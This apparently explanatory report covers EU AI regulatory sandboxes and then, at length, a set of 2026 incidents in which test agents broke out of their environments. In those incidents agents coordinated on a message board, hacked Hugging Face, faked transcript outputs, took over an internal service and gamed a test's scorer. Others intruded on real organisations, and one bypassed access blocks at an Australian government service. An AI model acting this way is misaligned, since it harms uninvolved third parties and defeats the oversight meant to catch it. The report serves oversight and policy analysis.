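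Other EU countries were well behind Spain. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count in which five countries were setting up a sandbox, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. The later deadline gives them more time but delays the evidence. Outside the EU, the UK and Norway had set up sandboxes for AI products by 2022.

Sandboxes also have too few places to test a general-purpose model one product at a time. If each of the 27 EU countries took 12 systems a year, there would be 324 places annually. If companies had built 5,000 products on Tern, testing each of them once would take more than 15 years, even if every place went to a product built on Tern.

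### Evidence from financial sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes have the longest record in finance, where the UK introduced them in 2016 for companies developing new financial technology. Marcelin summarises studies suggesting that these sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and increased venture investment. A World Bank report also found benefits for regulators, companies and consumers, but warned that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh these benefits.

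Investment figures need careful reading because companies volunteer for sandboxes and regulators choose which ones to admit. Suppose 100 companies apply and the regulator admits 40. Two years later, 24 of the 40 admitted companies (60%) have raised money, compared with 18 of the 60 rejected ones (30%), so the sandbox appears to have doubled a company's chances.

But suppose strong companies raise money 70% of the time and weak ones 20%, whether or not they enter a sandbox. If the regulator admitted 32 strong companies and 8 weak ones, about 24 of the 40 would raise money anyway. If it rejected 12 strong companies and 48 weak ones, about 18 of the 60 would. These figures could therefore occur even if the sandbox had no effect. A regulator with more suitable applicants than places could get better evidence by filling some of the places by lottery and tracking both the applicants the lottery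 admitted and those it turned away.

The money a company raises is also a poor measure of safety. Investors may treat a place in a sandbox as a sign of official approval, and the company may then grow faster even if its product hasn't improved. An authority that wants to know whether its AI sandbox protects the public should count complaints, incidents and failed inspections after products leave the sandbox, and compare the counts with those for similar products that never took part.

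Financial products are a reasonable guide to the hospital assistant, since a payment app also has a stated use and identifiable customers, but they are a much worse guide to Tern.

### Scarce expertise and uneven standards

How well a sandbox works depends on the competence of its supervisors. Marcelin warns that some national authorities will have more resources than others, and that companies may choose the least demanding sandbox. The EDPS doubted that authorities could judge an applicant's economic viability, one of the draft's selection criteria. Judging whether a red team has tested a language model properly is probably even harder.

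Countries can pool their staff in a joint sandbox, use the EU's network of testing facilities, and ask the Commission for tools and technical support. They can also bring in specialist testers, as Singapore does, although the authority still needs someone who can tell a good test from a poor one.

Under the final rules, authorities should apply the AI Board's templates and change them only where strictly necessary, whereas the draft only required authorities to take them into account. Common templates will make exit reports from different countries easier to compare, but supervisors' skill may still vary between countries. The rules also aim for authorities to recognise each other's results, so a weak trial in one country could make it easier to bring an assistant to market in all the others.

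### Reasons to stay away

Companies may also see too little benefit in joining. Calder would have to pay a fee, assign engineers and show its product's weaknesses to an authority that keeps all its enforcement powers. In return it would get advice, some of which it could buy from a law firm. Protection from fines has limited value for high-risk systems until the main requirements begin to apply. The Omnibus delayed that date to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

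The hospital start-up has more to gain. It usually pays nothing, and it can find out how much checking by doctors the law requires before it sells the assistant to 50 hospitals. Sandboxes will therefore probably attract small companies with unusual products more than the makers of the largest models. A regulator should not take a low number of problems among these volunteers as evidence about the rest of the market.

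### When the adviser is also the regulator

Suppose the authority tells the start-up that a doctor's signature is sufficient oversight, and a year later it learns that doctors are signing letters without reading them. The authority would then have to decide whether the arrangement it recommended was unlawful, and it may hesitate to criticise its own advice. The Act adds to this pressure by making faster market access one of a sandbox's objectives and requiring authorities to use their discretion to support innovation.

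The Act keeps the authorities' corrective powers intact, and a participant that ignores the guidance loses its protection from fines. An authority can also assign different staff to advice and enforcement. Under Europalov's text, an independent body may evaluate the sandboxes, though requiring this evaluation would help more.

Commentators disagree more broadly about whether so much experimentation is desirable. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the AI Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning" and argues that this makes the Act less stable. A later trial may change the regulator's view after a company has complied with last year's guidance. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) is more hopeful about a related proposal for sandboxes in every sector, which it sees as a way to simplify regulation from the bottom up and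 build a shared European culture of innovation.

EU countries agreed to that proposal as a non-binding recommendation on 4 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, it allows temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Article 57 of the AI Act goes less far, protecting participants from some fines without suspending the Act's requirements. The recommendation also calls for procedures to end harmful experiments and encourages countries to agree on how to collect results and evaluate sandboxes. If countries also collect results from rejected applicants, later studies could separate the effect of a sandbox from the quality of the companies it admits.

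## What incidents and their investigation have revealed

In a sandbox trial, as in other planned tests, somebody chooses the questions in advance. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 exposed failures that no test plan had covered, and left records that outsiders could compare with a company's own account.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that it did not intend to release. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone in an isolated test environment, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack over the internet on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July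 they broke into parts of its production systems and copied private code.

The agents were trying to pass the test, and some of its tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Outside testers had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. The attack showed that agents would also cooperate without OpenAI's permission and cheat in ways that harm another company.

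OpenAI's report also shows how much its staff had seen beforehand:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the hacking tests; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
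| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been hacked |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its tests with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites OpenAI's report as evidence that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. A regulator should therefore ask for security alerts and what staff decided about each one, as well as confirmed incidents. On 6 July OpenAI had two serious alerts on record, but its report does not indicate that the people handling them expected an attack on another company.

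### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe three visits between 29 July and 16 August, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered:

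- the models involved
- their instructions
- the sequence of events
- the agents' reasoning
- any concealment
- any collaboration
- whether the test itself had contributed

OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The researchers spoke in depth with nine employees and could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the research model, which powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers could not use it either.

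The original plan allowed only two days. At that stage the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. A set chosen that way can show how an attack unfolded but not what share of agents took part, because it leaves out agents that did nothing suspicious. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, whether or not they had joined the attack.

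To look for missing records, Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A regulator could use the same method to check whether a company has handed over everything. Its precision is limited, since even if all 100 messages had matched, up to 3% could still be missing under the 3/n rule. It also doesn't cover agents that communicated elsewhere.

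| Subject | What the logs supported | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Models | About 95% of the attacking agents used the research model and 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether a few used other models |
| Motive | Agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Whether they would do something worse in other circumstances |
| Cooperation | Agents shared discoveries and gave each other assignments | How far training had taught them to do so |
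| Concealment | At least 96 transcripts contained faked outputs | Whether more skilful faking went unnoticed |

Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for clues about the scoring program so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's account describes them as trying to steal the solutions. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions would do little to stop an agent that is trying to fool the scoring program.

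The two reports also seem to disagree about whether the logs are reliable. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in about 7% of their transcripts, although all the cases they noticed were small experiments. The reports may refer to different copies of the logs. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs, and checking its claims was outside their remit. A regulator could settle the matter by obtaining and comparing every stored copy of those 96 transcripts.

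Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers relied on AI agents to read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and sometimes described malicious actions too charitably. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. In a similar case, a regulator could have people read a random sample and repeat the rest of the analysis with another company's model.

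### What the investigation left out

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It let the researchers quote only thirty snippets of raw reasoning and removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, so readers can at least see where the important gaps are.

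The agreed scope was a bigger limitation because it excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security failure, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. The researchers give the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all of their transcripts date from 7 July or later. The decision on 27 June to let the tests continue therefore fell within the formal period, but the agreed questions did not cover it.

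Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI had known and when. Alert records, internal messages and interviews could largely answer that, but the researchers had no power to demand them. The European Commission can request documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and has since sent the two companies questions about such incidents.

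Finding out why the agents behaved this way takes longer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to look for the training runs that reinforced the behaviour and assess whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI's own review found that agents had earned rewards in training for getting around restrictions, and that they probed forbidden systems more often as one training run went on. This explanation is plausible and unflattering for OpenAI, but the outside researchers did not check it.

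OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A regulator could test this by running the system on the July transcripts, along with others that OpenAI did not use to build it. But staff had received an alert on 27 June and let the tests continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A regulator could plant a realistic alert at night and time the response.

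### Misconfigured tests at other companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 stored test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest from April, in which its models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment.

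The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Opus 4.7** recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- **Mythos 5** considered the possibility but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
- **An unreleased test model** concluded that its target was real and stopped.

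Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but cautions that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish this. It also argues that the three cases were mainly operational failures, because it had given the models false information. This reasonably explains why the attacks began, but it is a weaker defence of Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising its mistake.

The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. A spot check of Anthropic's records would probably have missed them too. A random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six runs, and even a sample of 10,000 would have had only a 36% chance. A company has to keep and search all its transcripts to find events this rare.

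Meta and Google have also confirmed incidents in misconfigured tests. Mission Local reports that Meta's models, like Anthropic's, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems.

### Testers in government face the same risk

Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute reported 19 such actions, across 10 of 122 runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of the actions came from Mythos 5, and that in one case an agent tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's finding that the attempts failed and that it knows of no resulting harm.

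In these tests, the agents were intentionally given internet access. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what not to do online. It had also disabled some of the models' safeguards. The institute's general network monitoring detected the unusual traffic, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Unlike OpenAI, the institute stopped its tests the first time staff traced an alert to the agents.

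Testing very capable models can therefore endanger people who have nothing to do with the test, even when a public body runs it. The number of agents adds to the danger. Suppose each agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of a test environment. If Calder runs 20,000 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%

If the agents can communicate, one success may be enough to let the others out. A regulator should therefore examine the test environment before a hacking test begins, whether Calder, a contractor or the regulator itself is running it. The summer's incidents suggest these checks:

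- Someone independent tries to reach the internet from every machine the agents can use.
- The instructions state accurately which systems are in and out of bounds.
- Agents working on separate tasks cannot leave messages for one another.
- Testers remove impossible tasks where they can, and let an agent report that it cannot finish.
- A named person watches the activity live and can stop every run at once.
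- The contract says whether the company or the contractor is responsible for each control.

These checks take time, and tighter isolation can make a test less realistic. For example, testers cannot measure how well an agent would use the internet in an attack if it has no internet access. They can recover some realism with simulated websites and services. If they need live access, they can restrict it to a short list of sites whose owners have agreed to take part.

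### Why California required no report

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. But at a hearing on 10 August, an official from the governor's emergency office said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reports. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists four kinds of incident:

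- **Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights,** if it leads to death or injury. Nobody reported an injury.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk,** which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nothing in the published accounts approaches this scale.
- **Loss of control of a model,** if it causes death or injury. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.
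- **Deception by a model to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring,** if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

The last category fits best because some agents faked parts of their records. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording is narrower, because the exclusion appears only in the clause on deception and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The state would still have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state's official gave his view 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published detailed evidence of the faked records.

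A lower reporting threshold would have made disclosure mandatory instead of voluntary, and it could have covered the agents' takeover of an internal service in early July. The state might then have been able to ask why the tests were about to resume. A lower threshold would not have sped up OpenAI's disclosure, because the company went public within two days of the alert that led it to discover the attack.

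The EU's threshold is lower, because the AI Act counts serious harm to property as a serious incident without requiring $1 billion in damage. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI, a signatory, determined on 20 July that its agents were involved in the attack, so its deadline would have been 25 July. It could have argued that the Act does not cover models still being tested. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, although the version in the test ran with fewer safeguards.

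### Twelve weeks without a warning

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. According to the AI Incident Database, Australian officials said the agent had accessed non-public files and written files to an internal server, but that they knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

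Unless the agency had noticed the intrusion itself, it had no reason during those 12 weeks to remove the files or close the route the agent had used. Evidence can also be lost during a delay. If the agency kept its access logs for 60 days, it would have deleted those for 18 June by 17 August, and its statement about personal information would have depended on OpenAI's records alone.

A deadline that runs from discovery would have removed only part of this delay, because more than half of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI noticed anything. Both SB 53 and the Code start their deadlines when the company knows of an incident. A company that rarely searches its logs will therefore face fewer deadlines than one that searches every day. A regulator could correct this by requiring companies to search the records of their agents' internet activity at fixed intervals, such as once a week.

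### Which logs to keep

Anthropic could investigate April's intrusions in July because it still had the transcripts. OpenAI's investigators had more trouble. Most of their transcripts lacked some activity and none had exact times for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct the times. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained enough control of the service to make deleting messages feasible. For later verification, Calder would need to keep:

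- a list of every test and training run that used tools, so that an auditor can tell if one is missing
- full transcripts, including any reasoning, with the time of each action
- network records from equipment that the agents cannot reach
- the instructions, permissions and safeguards in force during each run
- security alerts, with the names of those who reviewed them and what they decided
- an encrypted copy of each model version involved in an incident, so that investigators can test it again

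Calder should store these on a separate system that lets software add records but not change them, and send the regulator a hash of the records each day. This would not help if an agent fakes an output before the system records it, so investigators should compare transcripts with the network records.

Existing retention rules cover only some of the records an incident investigation may need. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of published safety documents for five years, and the Code requires signatories to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. Neither duty clearly covers the ordinary transcript of a run that nobody has yet recognised as an incident, the kind of record Anthropic needed in July.

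Storage would not be a serious obstacle to keeping test records. If each transcript has 5 million tokens at four bytes per token, 141,006 transcripts would need about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Keeping customers' conversations for as long would create a much greater privacy risk, so a regulator could set a shorter retention period for them.

### What incident counts leave out

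Public counts include only incidents that someone detected and disclosed. In July, KQED warned that silence from companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind did not mean they had avoided incidents, and both have since confirmed some. Mission Local mentions that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, which became public only when Reuters reported it months later. Starting in 2027, California will publish annual summaries of reported incidents, but under the current threshold they would not include a case like the one involving Hugging Face.

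Even disclosed cases can take months to enter a database. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, is dated 1 September, but the first intrusion happened in April. A rise in the September count could therefore reflect what agents did in the spring.

Rates are also hard to compare. The AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found intrusions in about 0.004% of the runs it searched. The institute gave its agents internet access and counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic searched many different tests and reported only successful intrusions. The 2,000-fold difference therefore doesn't show that the institute's tests were that much more dangerous.

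A company that monitors its agents well can also look worse than one that does not. Suppose Calder has 20 incidents and detects 60% of them, while a rival has 40 and detects 10%. If both report everything they find, Calder will report 12 and the rival 4. A regulator who ranked them by these figures, without knowing each company's detection rate, would investigate the wrong one.
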